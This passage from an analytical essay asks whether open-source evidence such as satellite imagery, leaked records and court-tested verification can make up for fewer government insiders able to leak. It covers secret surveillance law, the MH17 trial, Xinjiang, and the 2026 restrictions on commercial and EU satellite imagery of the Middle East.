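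Once the theory was public, people could test it. The Board concluded that Section 215 didn't provide an adequate legal basis for the programme, partly because the records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation and because the section didn't authorise the NSA to collect anything.

Wyden was an insider too, though he never leaked the theory. He turned a fairly deep secret into a shallow one, and without him Bankston would have had much less reason to guess. Wyden is now giving a similar warning about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, including their conversations with Americans. In a March speech, *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights* (2026), he said that successive administrations had refused to declassify a matter of "secret law" affecting Americans' privacy.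 Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that he set out the details in a classified letter to colleagues.

The government can keep withholding a secret after people learn that it exists. Wyden says that a court ruling also found serious violations of Americans' constitutional rights in the use of Section 702 (The Intercept, 2026). His office describes the ruling and the secret interpretation as separate problems. The government missed the legal deadline for declassifying the ruling in September (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*) and was still withholding it on 29 October (Laperruque, 2026, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*). The privacy group EPIC could at least sue for the ruling, because it knew the ruling existed.

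### A prison and a rule

Suppose a government builds a secret prison in a desert. At first this is a deep secret, but a satellite that photographs the desert every day will record the new road, walls and guard towers even if nobody suspects a prison. Software that compares images can then flag the change to someone looking for illegal mines. The guards may also accidentally reveal the prison. In 2018, researchers found military bases in Syria and Afghanistan on a fitness company's public map because it showed runs that soldiers had recorded.

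The images wouldn't show who the prisoners were or who had ordered their detention. A more careful government could also avoid building anything, as the CIA did when it held prisoners from its rendition flights in a basement in Bucharest. But exposing a large new prison in open country probably doesn't require an insider.

Suppose a benefits agency secretly changes how its software selects people for fraud investigations. The agency has 100,000 claimants and enough staff to investigate 2,000 of them a year. The software used to give every claimant the same chance of selection, but now it is twice as likely to select a claimant born abroad.

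| | Claimants | Investigated under old rule | Investigated under new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 10,000 | 200 | 364 |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 1,800 | 1,636 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If the agency publishes only the total, outsiders will see no change. A charity that suspected the rule had changed could survey 500 randomly chosen claimants born abroad. Under the new rule, it would expect about 18 of them to be under investigation, compared with 10 under the old rule. If the old rule still applied, a survey would find 18 or more only a little over 1% of the time, so that result would be fairly good evidence of the change.

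A charity that didn't know which group to suspect would be much worse off. If it surveyed twenty groups of 500 and the agency had changed nothing, there would still be more than a one in five chance of finding a gap that large in at least one group. A deep secret therefore makes the evidence weaker as well as harder to find. Even if the gap were real, the charity couldn't tell from it whether the agency had used birthplace deliberately or had used something that goes with it, such as a recent change of address.

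Outsiders can sometimes start from individual cases instead. The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that the office had stopped payments to many parents who used the same childminding agency. But it was the Dutch data protection authority, which had legal powers to investigate the tax office, that established in 2020 that the office had unlawfully used nationality to assess risk.

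Even a copy of a watch-list may not reveal the rule for deciding who goes on it. In 2023 the hacker maia arson crimew found a 2019 version of America's no-fly list on an airline's unsecured server. It contained names and dates of birth but not the reasons for listing anyone.

Pozen doubts that secret laws can be very deep secrets, because the government has to tell the people who enforce them. This is a good argument when hundreds of caseworkers apply a rule, since any of them might object to it. It is much weaker when software applies the rule, because the caseworkers may see only a list of names, and perhaps only a few managers and programmers know that anything has changed. The people the rule harms may then notice its effects, but an insider may be the only person who can say what the rule is.

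### What a hacker can't steal

Hackers have obtained a president's medical details and a minister's classified speech, but hacking can't reveal a decision that nobody wrote down. Officials who expect trouble often avoid putting things in writing, and the CIA traditionally arranged covert operations so that the United States could plausibly deny its role. The records officials do keep may be false, like the count of enemy dead at My Lai.

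The record must also be on a system that the hacker can reach. The large Mexican archive came from a ministry's email and the Xinjiang one from county police computers, which probably weren't those governments' best-protected systems. Governments often keep their most sensitive files on networks that aren't connected to the internet. The Stuxnet virus still got into an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, but attacks on such networks usually need someone to carry a device inside, knowingly or not.

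An outsider must then recognise what the record means. R3D could make sense of the Mexican army's emails partly because Citizen Lab had already found spyware on the victims' phones. AI models make this easier, because they can read all four million emails instead of searching for a few keywords, and can compare them with what officials said in public. But if officials gave an order under a harmless-sounding code name that they never explained in writing, a model may miss it just as a reporter would.

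## Whether outside evidence can make up for fewer leakers

Leakers miss secrets too, so outside channels don't have to catch everything in order to replace them. The substitution claim, that they can make up for a fall in the number of people able to leak, needs four premises:

1. Outside evidence covers the same wrongs that insiders used to expose.
2. It doesn't itself depend on insiders.
3. People believe it.
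4. Institutions act on it.

### Coverage and hidden help

The best argument that outside evidence can make up for fewer leakers is that it has exposed things no leaker did. Nobody leaked a list of Xinjiang's camps, but reporters found hundreds of them with satellite images. Satellites can photograph a building site even if nobody working there objects to it, and even in countries where a leaker might be executed.

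The argument against is partly that orders and legal theories often leave no trace, but outsiders also miss physical acts. On 24 March 2017 Syrian forces dropped a sarin bomb on the town of al-Lataminah. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, said in *We aren’t telling you what we think* (Garnett, 2020) that his group couldn't find a single social media post about it. Bellingcat only looked closely after the international chemical weapons inspectorate said it was investigating. Syrian rescue workers then supplied one video of a heavy piece of debris, which Higgins thought might be ballast from a Syrian chemical bomb. The inspectors later confirmed this by measuring it. So outsiders could help identify the bomb, but only after somebody had told them about the attack.

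Outside evidence depends on insiders in some cases but not in others. People could read Xinjiang's tender notices and film the missile at Minab without an official's help. But bribed clerks supplied some of the phone records in the Navalny case, former police officers interpreted the Belarusian files, and a senator's hints led outsiders to speculate about the Patriot Act. None of these people did as much as Ellsberg or Snowden. A government with fewer employees would have fewer people able to give even this limited help.

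### A model of the odds

A simple model shows how much an outside channel would have to catch. Suppose that *n* insiders know a secret and that each has the same small chance, *p*, of disclosing it, whatever the others do. The secret stays hidden only if all of them keep quiet, so:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, each insider's chance of exposing the wrongdoing, is 1%, then 300 insiders give a 95% chance of exposure. If software replaces all but 20 of them, the chance falls to 18%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

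If an outside channel catches 30% of secrets, regardless of whether anyone leaks them, a secret stays hidden only if the 20 insiders keep quiet (probability 0.82) and the channel misses it (probability 0.70). The probability of both is 0.57, so the chance of exposure is 43%. Getting back to 95% would take a channel that catches about 94% of secrets. A channel that catches 30% has the same effect as adding about 35 insiders, far fewer than the 280 this government has lost.

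The model probably overestimates how much 300 insiders would expose, so its result is weaker evidence against the substitution claim than it looks. People in one office share a boss, a career and often a view of the enemy, so they tend to keep quiet together, as the FBI's employees did about COINTELPRO. If nobody would ever leak half of the secrets, and each insider had a 2% chance of leaking each of the others, the average chance would still be 1%, but insiders could expose at most half of the secrets.

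| | Every secret has a 1% chance per insider | Half have a 2% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed with 300 insiders | 95% | 50% |
| Exposed with 20 insiders | 18% | 17% |
| With 20 insiders and a channel that catches 30% | 43% | 42% |
| Catch needed to match 300 insiders | 94% | 40% |

If insiders would never have exposed half of the secrets anyway, outside evidence has much less to replace. Expecting it to catch 40% is still demanding, but no longer absurd.

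The table assumes that the channel is as likely to catch a secret that nobody would leak as any other. In practice, insiders and the channel may miss the same secrets. In the first version of the model, 20 insiders expose 18% of secrets and the channel exposes 30%. Together they would expose 48% if they never exposed the same secret, but only 30% if the channel caught every secret that insiders leaked. If a fifth of secrets leave no trace and the channel catches all the rest, the combined total would still be only about 84%.

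Insiders can also help outside investigators by giving them hints, which is less risky than handing over a document. Suppose each insider has a 3% chance of giving a hint, and a single hint doubles the investigators' chance of exposing wrongdoing from 30% to 60%. With 300 insiders, somebody will almost certainly give a hint. With 20, the chance of a hint is 46%, so the investigators' average chance of success is about 44%. With no insiders, it is 30%. Hints therefore make the remaining insiders more useful, and if they are independent of leaks, they raise the total chance of exposure with 20 insiders from 43% to 54%. But because past investigators may have had such hints, their successes overstate what they would find in a government with hardly anyone left to talk to them.

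### Whether people believe it

A disclosure achieves little if nobody believes it. Erik Lin-Greenberg and Theo Milonopoulos, the political scientists who wrote about China's missile silos, tested whether commercial satellite images change people's minds. Lin-Greenberg describes the design in a set of lecture slides, *Emerging Technology + International Security*. In January 2020, the researchers surveyed 2,067 Americans, a sample with too many veterans and too few Hispanic people and higher earners. Participants read that the president had announced a rival country was speeding up its nuclear weapons programme and preparing to test a missile that could hit the United States. Some then read that satellite images from the CIA, Planet or the Brookings Institution, a think tank, confirmed or contradicted the president. A second experiment tested images that revealed something governments had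 not acknowledged.

*Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) reports that commercial images shifted opinion and could strengthen or weaken the effect of similar information from the government, depending on what they showed. Participants rated American intelligence agencies as more capable than a commercial firm (3.77 to 3.29 on a five-point scale) but also as more politicised (3.16 to 2.89 on a four-point scale). Ratings for a think tank were close to the firm's.

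The condition in which the images contradicted the president is the most relevant, because it resembles an outsider catching a government in a false statement. It is an easy version of that task, though, because the scenario named no president whom participants might already love or hate, and no official tried to discredit the images. The slides also state that images influence people more than traditional leaks do, but the verification experiment can't show that because none of its three sources was a leaker.

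Real governments respond to accusations, and their denials can be surprisingly effective. In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) asked 954 Americans to read an invented report that warships had sunk two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Independent observers said the ships looked Iranian. Half the participants then read that Iran had admitted the attack, and half that Iran had denied it. Support for retaliation, which ranged from public condemnation to war, was nearly 14 points lower on a 100-point scale among those who read the denial. When the experiment was repeated with 477 other people and Qatar as the attacker, the effect was about 50% larger.

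A third experiment, with 492 people, again used Iran but made the evidence much stronger. Sailors identified the ships, the US government released satellite images, and other governments and journalists supplied evidence that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack. The effect of a denial shrank to less than a quarter of its size in the first Iranian experiment and was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. The denial still made people less certain that Iran was responsible. (An earlier experiment by other researchers, about an explosion at a NATO base, had found no significant effect of denial on support for military action.)

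Strong and varied evidence can therefore overcome most of a denial's effect on what people want done. But the strong version included proof of who gave the order, which outsiders seldom have. All three experiments also concerned a foreign attacker. Qatar's denials worked better than Iran's, probably because Americans found Qatar more believable. People might well be even more willing to accept a denial from their own government.

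Some people won't be persuaded by any amount of evidence. Higgins said that committed doubters never consider the evidence as a whole, and dismiss an entire case just by claiming that "one pixel is out of place".

### What a court needs

Judges and jurors have to consider the evidence as a whole, but they also ask where it came from. Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors’ trust* describes a mock trial that used a real video of an airstrike in Yemen, which someone had posted on Twitter and Bellingcat had verified. The video appeared to show a second strike hitting while rescuers pulled an injured person from the rubble. The defence objected that nobody knew for certain who had filmed it, so nobody could question that person.

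The objection had some effect. Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, in *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, report that the mock jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert witnesses, and spent little time on the possibility of a fake. They were more troubled that the person who made the video couldn't testify, but they mostly discussed whether the evidence was enough to prove the defendant guilty. A leaker who comes forward can answer questions in court, but an anonymous leaker can't, and neither can an anonymous cameraman.

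Investigators can't produce a missing witness, but they can show how they handled video evidence. The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2020, sets standards for this. It covers information that anyone can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. That includes satellite images and tender notices but presumably not phone records from a bribed clerk. The Protocol isn't law, so a court can accept or reject evidence whether or not investigators followed it.

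Suppose an investigator finds a video of a military convoy on a social network. Under the Protocol, the investigator saves the video file with its metadata, the web address, the page's source code and the surrounding comments, and records who made the copy and when. A screenshot would preserve little beyond the picture. Software then computes a hash of the video file, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if anyone altered the file. The investigator stores the original, works on a copy, and keeps a log of everyone who handles either.

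If the hash still matches five years later, the file hasn't changed since the investigator saved it, but the video may not have been genuine to begin with. Under the Protocol, investigators should therefore also examine who posted it, what technical data the file contains, and whether the content fits the supposed place and time. They should test more than one explanation, because search results can easily reinforce what they already believe. They should also collect no more personal data than they need, and consider whether their work could endanger the people in the footage.

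Following such rules from the start is much easier than applying them afterwards. When lawyers asked Bellingcat to share material with the European Court of Human Rights, its researchers had to rewrite their published work to make it usable as evidence. The group then began developing an archive it could build up during each investigation.

### Flight MH17

The material that Bellingcat had to rewrite was about the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, the most successful case so far of outside evidence leading to a court judgment. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed the plane over eastern Ukraine, where the army was fighting Russian-backed separatists. All 298 people on board died. Global Issues' *UN aviation council finds Russia responsible for downing of Malaysian Airlines flight* (2025) reports that 196 of them were Dutch, and that the Netherlands set up a Joint Investigation Team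 that August with Australia, Malaysia, Belgium and Ukraine.

Local people had filmed and photographed a Buk, a tracked vehicle that fires anti-aircraft missiles, on the region's roads that day. Bellingcat's volunteers worked out where each picture was taken, then matched the vehicle's markings and damage to those of a Buk filmed the month before in a Russian army convoy. They traced that convoy to the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk. In 2018 the official investigators reached the same conclusion.

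Bellingcat helped the investigators, though it didn't testify. When its researchers found a Russian soldier's social media profile, they showed it to the official team before publishing, because the soldier would probably delete it as soon as the story appeared. They also passed on videos and photographs that people had sent them, and gave up some scoops by doing so.

The MH17 trial of four men began in March 2020, and the District Court of The Hague gave its verdict on 17 November 2022. The court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) lets readers separate the open-source evidence from the rest.

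| Evidence | Where it came from | What it helped to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of the Buk on the road | Residents and the internet | The route to the launch site, and that one missile was missing afterwards |
| Pictures of a smoke trail | A named witness in Torez, an unidentified person in Snizhne | The direction of the launch |
| Satellite images from before and after | Satellites | New tracks and a scorched patch in a field |
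| Phone calls and mast data | Interception and phone networks | Who arranged the Buk's transport, and its route |
| Witness M58 | A fighter on the separatist side | The launch itself |
| Metal fragments | Wreckage and a crew member's body | That the weapon was a Buk missile |

The smoke trail mattered because each set of photographs gave a line of sight, and the two lines crossed just west of the village of Pervomaiskyi. The witness in Torez said he took his pictures from his balcony at 16.25. Forensic specialists examined his camera and memory card, and Dutch meteorologists checked the time. Investigators found the Snizhne pictures online, and the court had only an upload date and a file date for them. A volunteer working online could have drawn both lines but couldn't have examined the memory card.

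The witness M58 was about as close to an insider as the case had. He had served in a reconnaissance group under one of the accused, Leonid Kharchenko. He described hearing a tracked vehicle and a loud explosion, seeing a missile zigzag upwards, and then finding a Buk with one missile missing. His comrades were delighted because they thought they had hit a military plane, then horrified when they learned it was a passenger plane. His statements varied on details such as times and distances, but the court believed the core of his account.

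The judges thought each type of evidence was strong by itself and that together they left no reasonable doubt about the weapon or the launch site. They found it inconceivable that anyone had faked so many kinds of evidence so quickly. By contrast, they said, Russia had repeatedly presented material that proved to be forged or showed clear signs of tampering.

The court relied heavily on the intercepted calls to decide who was guilty, because the photographs and fragments didn't show that. The calls showed that Sergey Dubinskiy had ordered the Buk's transport and that Kharchenko had escorted it. Igor Girkin, the separatists' military commander, never mentioned a Buk in the calls before the launch. The court convicted him because he had the authority to decide whether his forces used one, accepted that they shot down aircraft, and helped to get the Buk back to Russia. All three received life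 sentences. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Prosecution and trial* records that prosecutors had also sought a life sentence for Oleg Pulatov, who met the convoy in Snizhne that day. Nobody could establish what he said there, and the court acquitted him.

The calls were outside evidence in that no willing insider supplied them, but a private investigator couldn't have recorded them. The defence complained that much of the evidence came from or through Ukraine's security service. The judges answered that prosecutors had acknowledged this and checked the material. A government that wrongs its own citizens inside its own borders may have no hostile neighbour recording its officers' phones, or none willing to share the recordings. Even with the intercepts and M58, the court couldn't determine who ordered the launch or why.

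Russia's denials helped rule out a possible defence for the accused. The court found that Russia had controlled the separatists, which made the war international. Soldiers in such a war can sometimes claim immunity for fighting, but both Russia and the accused denied that the men belonged to Russia's forces. The court therefore treated them as civilians who had no right to fire at any aircraft.

International rulings followed in 2025. On 12 May the council of the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, voted that Russia had breached international air law. It had never before ruled on the merits of a dispute between member states, according to ICAO (2025). In July the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible, in a judgment that Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, calls a landmark.

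These rulings made an official finding, but no one has gone to prison for the attack as a result. The District Court of The Hague awarded more than 16 million euros in compensation (*Summary of the day in court*, 2022). The Moscow Times (2025) reports that Russia refuses to extradite the convicted men and appealed against the aviation ruling to the International Court of Justice in September 2025, arguing that the air convention doesn't apply to armed conflict. In November 2026, ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reported that Moscow intends to use the case to expose the investigators' bias. A Russian court jailed Girkin in 2024, but for extremism, after he criticised how President Putin was fighting the war in Ukraine.

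MH17 was also an unusually favourable case. The victims' governments were rich and angry, and they were able to prosecute because Ukraine had transferred its jurisdiction to the Netherlands. Even so, the criminal verdict came more than eight years after the plane was shot down.

### What followed in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, the accused government controlled the territory, the witnesses and the courts. China isn't a member of the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor declined in December 2020 to open an investigation. China also doesn't accept that other states can sue it at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention. Foreign governments that believed the evidence were mostly limited to sanctions, trade restrictions and statements.

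The United States went furthest. In October 2019 it restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations, including police bodies in Xinjiang and makers of surveillance equipment. In July 2020 it imposed sanctions on Chen Quanguo, the region's party secretary, and Zhu Hailun, who had signed the secret telegram on running the camps. In March 2021 the European Union, Britain and Canada joined it in imposing sanctions on other officials. Since June 2022 US law has treated anything made in Xinjiang as involving forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise, and customs officers have stopped thousands of shipments.

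It is hard to tell how much of this was due to outside evidence, because insiders leaked the Xinjiang Papers and the China Cables during the same period. The dates partly help, since the export restrictions came about six weeks before the first of those leaks, when the public evidence consisted mostly of satellite images, tender notices, the police app and the accounts of former detainees. So outside evidence and testimony were enough for at least one serious measure, although Washington was also fighting a trade war with Beijing and had other reasons to act.

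The United Nations did much less. In August 2022 its human rights office concluded that China might have committed crimes against humanity. Five weeks later the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating that conclusion. Few of the countries that voted against the debate can have doubted that the camps existed. Better evidence would probably not have changed their votes, because many of them depended on Chinese trade and loans or did not want to set a precedent for such debates.

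Inside China, disclosure first changed the government's account of the camps. In October 2018 Xinjiang amended its regulations to authorise "vocational" training centres for people influenced by extremism, and officials began to defend what they had denied to the United Nations two months earlier. Some camps later closed, but official figures compiled by Human Rights Watch show that Xinjiang prosecuted about 540,000 people between 2017 and 2021, so many people who had left the camps may have been in prison.

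Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* suggests that governments may give up some covert operations if they expect satellites to expose them. If so, outside evidence could prevent wrongdoing without a court or parliament having to act. The evidence from Xinjiang is discouraging, because the compound near Shufu was built in 2019, after newspapers around the world had published satellite pictures of others like it.

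China isn't known to have punished any official for detaining people in the camps. Chen left his post in December 2021 without a public explanation. The best-known official punished over the camps is Wang Yongzhi, a county leader whom the authorities prosecuted after he released more than 7,000 detainees. His case became public through the Xinjiang Papers, which an insider leaked. Like the satellite images, that leak isn't known to have led Beijing to hold anyone responsible for the detentions.

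## How governments already restrict outside evidence

China answered the satellite pictures of its camps mostly with denials, but a government can also stop people from collecting such evidence. It can order a supplier to withhold data or press it to do so voluntarily. It can take data offline or never publish it. It can also punish people who obtain or sell the data. How well these measures work depends mainly on who else has the data.

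### Shutter control

American companies need a federal licence to operate an imaging satellite. Under the licence, the government can order a company to stop taking or distributing images of a place for reasons of national security or foreign policy. This power, known as shutter control, grew out of a 1992 law. American courts almost never let the government stop a newspaper from printing what it already has, but shutter control can stop the newspaper from buying the images. Because the order goes to a satellite company rather than a newspaper, it largely avoids a First Amendment challenge, according to CJR.

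The US government has never formally used shutter control. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency instead bought exclusive rights to images of the country from Ikonos, the only commercial satellite that could then photograph it at a resolution of about one metre. The agency paid about $1.9 million a month for two months. Officials said they needed the extra coverage, but the Pentagon had sharper satellites of its own, so keeping the images from everyone else probably mattered at least as much. Buying the images was easier than using shutter control, partly because it left no government order for news organisations to challenge in court.

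A 1996 US law, the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, bars American companies from selling satellite images of Israel that are sharper than those available from foreign companies. Regulators applied the same limit to the Palestinian territories. For about two decades they set it at 2 metres per pixel, so a car was roughly two pixels long. The archaeologists Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley showed that foreign companies were already selling much sharper images, and in 2020 the regulators changed the limit to 40 centimetres.

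New licensing rules that year applied similar reasoning to the whole world. If foreign companies sell substantially the same images as an American satellite produces, the government can no longer use shutter control on that satellite. For other satellites, CJR reports, a restriction must cover the "smallest area" and last for "the shortest period necessary". An order covering much of the Middle East with no end date would be hard to reconcile with those limits. The rules don't limit what the government may ask a company to do voluntarily.

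### The blackout over the Iran war

On 6 March 2026, a week into the Iran war, Planet began holding back new satellite images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for 96 hours, though customers usually get images within hours. An AFP report carried by Space War noted that the delay didn't cover Iran. So for a few days customers could promptly see the damage America was doing in Iran, while images of damage to its Gulf bases were delayed.

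Within a week, Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran. A spokesperson said that the company had consulted experts inside and outside government but that no government had requested the change, according to Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*.

On 4 April Planet said it would withhold the images indefinitely, starting with those taken on 9 March. This time it said the US government had asked all satellite companies to do so. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that Planet expected the policy to last until the conflict ended, and would release individual pictures for urgent needs or in the public interest. Its competitor Vantor said the government hadn't contacted it. Both companies may be telling the truth, since Vantor already limited who could buy pictures of areas where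 American forces were operating. It had restricted images of US bases for years, according to CBS News.

A company can refuse a voluntary request, but it then has to seek its next contract from the government it refused. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images to monitor wars, says pressure from Washington matters to these companies "because the American government is their biggest customer" (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*). CJR reports that Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50% last year. Nobody has produced evidence that officials threatened to cancel a contract, but companies may comply without a threat to protect future business.

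Several satellite companies had already begun restricting images of Gaza in November 2023, after the *New York Times* used some to report on the positions of Israeli tanks, according to Semafor's *Satellite companies are restricting Gaza images* (2023). But no restriction before 2026 had covered so large an area for so long. Nathaniel Raymond, who runs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, understated this change when he told CJR that the only difference in 2026 was that the public knew.

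In early July Planet reopened its archive. According to the trade publication SatNews, the satellites had kept taking pictures and sending them to the ground, where software hid them from customers. About 250,000 images taken since 9 March became available, and they showed damage to nearly 800 Iranian military sites (Кенер, 2026, *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*). Because Planet kept its cameras on, historians and prosecutors can still use the pictures, even four months late.

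The restrictions continued. American attacks on Iran resumed on 7 July, and in late August Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) reported that journalists still lacked images of Iran and Gaza. On 6 October the American reseller Apollo Mapping said in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it couldn't deliver sharp images had shrunk significantly in recent weeks, and that some had been in Europe and North America.

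In November, however, restrictions still covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), which summarises *New York Times* reporting. On 30 November, *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (Euronews, 2026) named Planet among the companies still limiting images, including those of Gaza and southern Lebanon. On 2 December, the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, also citing the *New York Times*, reported that the limits continued. It is unclear whether Planet lifted its limits in July and later reimposed them, or only released older images.

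The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies, especially those with government contracts. Such a plan could turn an informal request into a standing condition of those contracts.

### Europe's unannounced delays

Many investigators turned to Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, which provides free images from its Sentinel satellites. The EU then began delaying the release of some of those images too.

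On 26 May, US officials asked for a delay in the release of satellite images, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). On 13 July, the Council of the EU (2026) ordered the European Commission to hold back Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data on part of the Gulf of Oman for 24 hours. Copernicus, the EU programme that runs the Sentinel satellites, had only promised to publish data within 24 hours, but it was usually much faster. For most of 2023, Sentinel-1 data took less than three hours on average, according to Malagis' *EU imposes 24 hour delay on Copernicus Sentinel data*.

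Two weeks later, the Council of the EU declared the publication of the order null and void in a one-sentence correction, *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). The delay continued. Every Sentinel image has a capture time and a publication time, so anyone can measure the delay. In *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, Williams (2026) used Bellingcat's analysis of image availability to identify four areas with a 24-hour delay.

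| Area | Delay began | Optical images (Sentinel-2) | Radar images (Sentinel-1) | Did the EU announce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Sea | 2025 | Delayed | Not delayed | No |
| Gulf of Aden | 2025 | Delayed | Not delayed | No |
| Eastern Mediterranean, all of Gaza, parts of Israel and the West Bank | 28 March 2026 | Delayed | Delayed | No |
| Gulf of Oman | 15 July 2026 | Delayed | Delayed | Yes, then withdrew the notice |

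The delays of 2025 followed American strikes on the Houthis, who control much of Yemen and were attacking ships. The United States had accused a Chinese company of supplying the Houthis with images for targeting, and Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* suggested that Europe was trying to prevent similar attacks. An EU spokesperson told Williams that the delay over Gaza was also a response to threats, in this case from the war with Iran, and not to events in Gaza.

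A week after Williams's article, the Commission admitted that it had "restrictive measures" but wouldn't confirm where they applied. A spokesperson said such procedures stay secret unless the Council decides otherwise, according to AFP's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). A day's delay does far less harm than an indefinite one, but when Israeli forces demolished homes in Hebron in late October, researchers had to wait until the 27th for a satellite image of the city's western half taken on the 26th.

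### The military reason

A short delay has a good military reason, because a picture taken this morning may show where aircraft are parked, which pier a ship is using or where a unit has moved its air defences. Planet said it wanted to stop Iran from using its images against American and allied personnel and civilians.

Most of that information is out of date within days. Sam Lair, who studies weapons at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, welcomed Planet's openness and agreed that adversaries shouldn't get commercial images for targeting. But he told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem". He doubted that an indefinite hold solved it, and guessed that embarrassing stories about the war had prompted the hold. Bill Greer, who once managed projects at the company that became Vantor, also suspected that the aim was to limit what the public could see. Neither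 had direct evidence of the government's motive.

The government's best answer to Lair would be that even a picture several weeks old could help Iran, because buildings don't move. If Iran can see which of its missiles missed a radar station, it can aim better next time. But this only matters if Iran can't get such a picture elsewhere, and it had already published its own satellite images of damaged American bases. In 2024 Iran acquired a satellite that a Chinese company had built and launched, and in May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying images to Iran. In September SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported that Russia was helping too.

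CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company, though a purchase through a middleman might never become public. But Kevin O'Connell, who ran the US Office of Space Commerce in President Trump's first term, has pointed out that China can easily supply pictures of the same places. An indefinite hold therefore probably hinders Iran's armed forces very little. It hinders American reporters much more, because they can't ask the Chinese or Russian government for help.

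### What investigators used instead

One person quoted in SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* called the sudden loss of American pictures "a shock for everybody". Investigators replaced some of the missing pictures by buying images from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany, and from the European company Airbus, which charges a few hundred dollars for one. By October, Godin could obtain pictures of Gaza newer than those on Google's maps (*Viral Google Maps Images Shared Widely This Week Show Gaza Ruins*, 2026).

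Free satellite images were good enough to show large objects. The *New York Times* used Copernicus to show the destruction of towns in southern Lebanon. Bloomberg found tankers that were probably loading at Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and Reuters identified a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometres nearby. Bellingcat used radar to map damage, and the *Washington Post* checked Iran's pictures of American bases against Sentinel-2.

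Chris Osieck and his colleagues used weather satellites to investigate Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran. The satellites' pictures are far too coarse to show a building, but the team modelled the smoke plumes and the wind, then combined the results with geolocated videos. New Lines Magazine, which published the work, bought sharper pictures from Airbus.

None of this replaced Planet's near-daily images of everywhere. A reporter who already knows where something happened can order an image of the place from Airbus, but Planet's images also helped people find events they hadn't heard about. Logan Williams of Bellingcat told CJR that his team had used them to track ships that smuggle stolen grain and often transmit false positions. Other reporters said they had to drop stories, including some about damage to American equipment.

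Investigators also lost detail. Ballinger's tool for monitoring destruction in Gaza combines European images with sharp American ones. Without the American images, it is harder to tell what kind of building stood at a site and what weapon destroyed it.

The delay mattered most just after an attack, because governments' accounts are most open to challenge in the first 24 to 72 hours, according to the open-source investigator Benjamin Strick. Even Planet's original 96-hour delay was longer than that. If the delay had begun a week earlier, the first satellite pictures of the school at Minab might have arrived only after Washington and Tehran had each settled on an account, although the missile video would still have come out.

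Videos from the ground were also harder to get. Iran had cut its internet connections to about 1% of normal, and Gulf governments detained dozens of people while suppressing pictures of Iranian drone attacks. Restricting satellite images does more damage during such a blackout than it would where many people are posting videos.

### China's disappearing records

Investigators could obtain many of the Chinese records they used only because officials had published them or stored them carelessly. In October 2019 the Xinjiang authorities ordered local offices to secure such files. After the first large leaks appeared that November, the Associated Press reported that officials in Urumqi had ordered staff to burn paper forms containing residents' details. The October order may be why the Xinjiang Police Files end in 2018, or the hacker may have copied them before then.

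Chinese websites have also taken down some tender notices for the camps, but researchers had saved copies. Not publishing a page is much more effective than removing it after somebody has noticed it. Since 2021, China has increasingly kept foreigners from seeing new records.

That autumn, shipping companies lost about 90% of the ship-tracking signals they normally received from stations on the Chinese coast, around the time a new law on personal information took effect. Satellites still picked up many ships' signals, though less reliably in crowded ports. From April 2023, CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off foreign universities' access to theses, conference papers and official statistics. Services that supply Chinese company records blocked many foreign users. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Beijing acted partly because American think tanks had used public Chinese data,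 including procurement records, to study its military technology.

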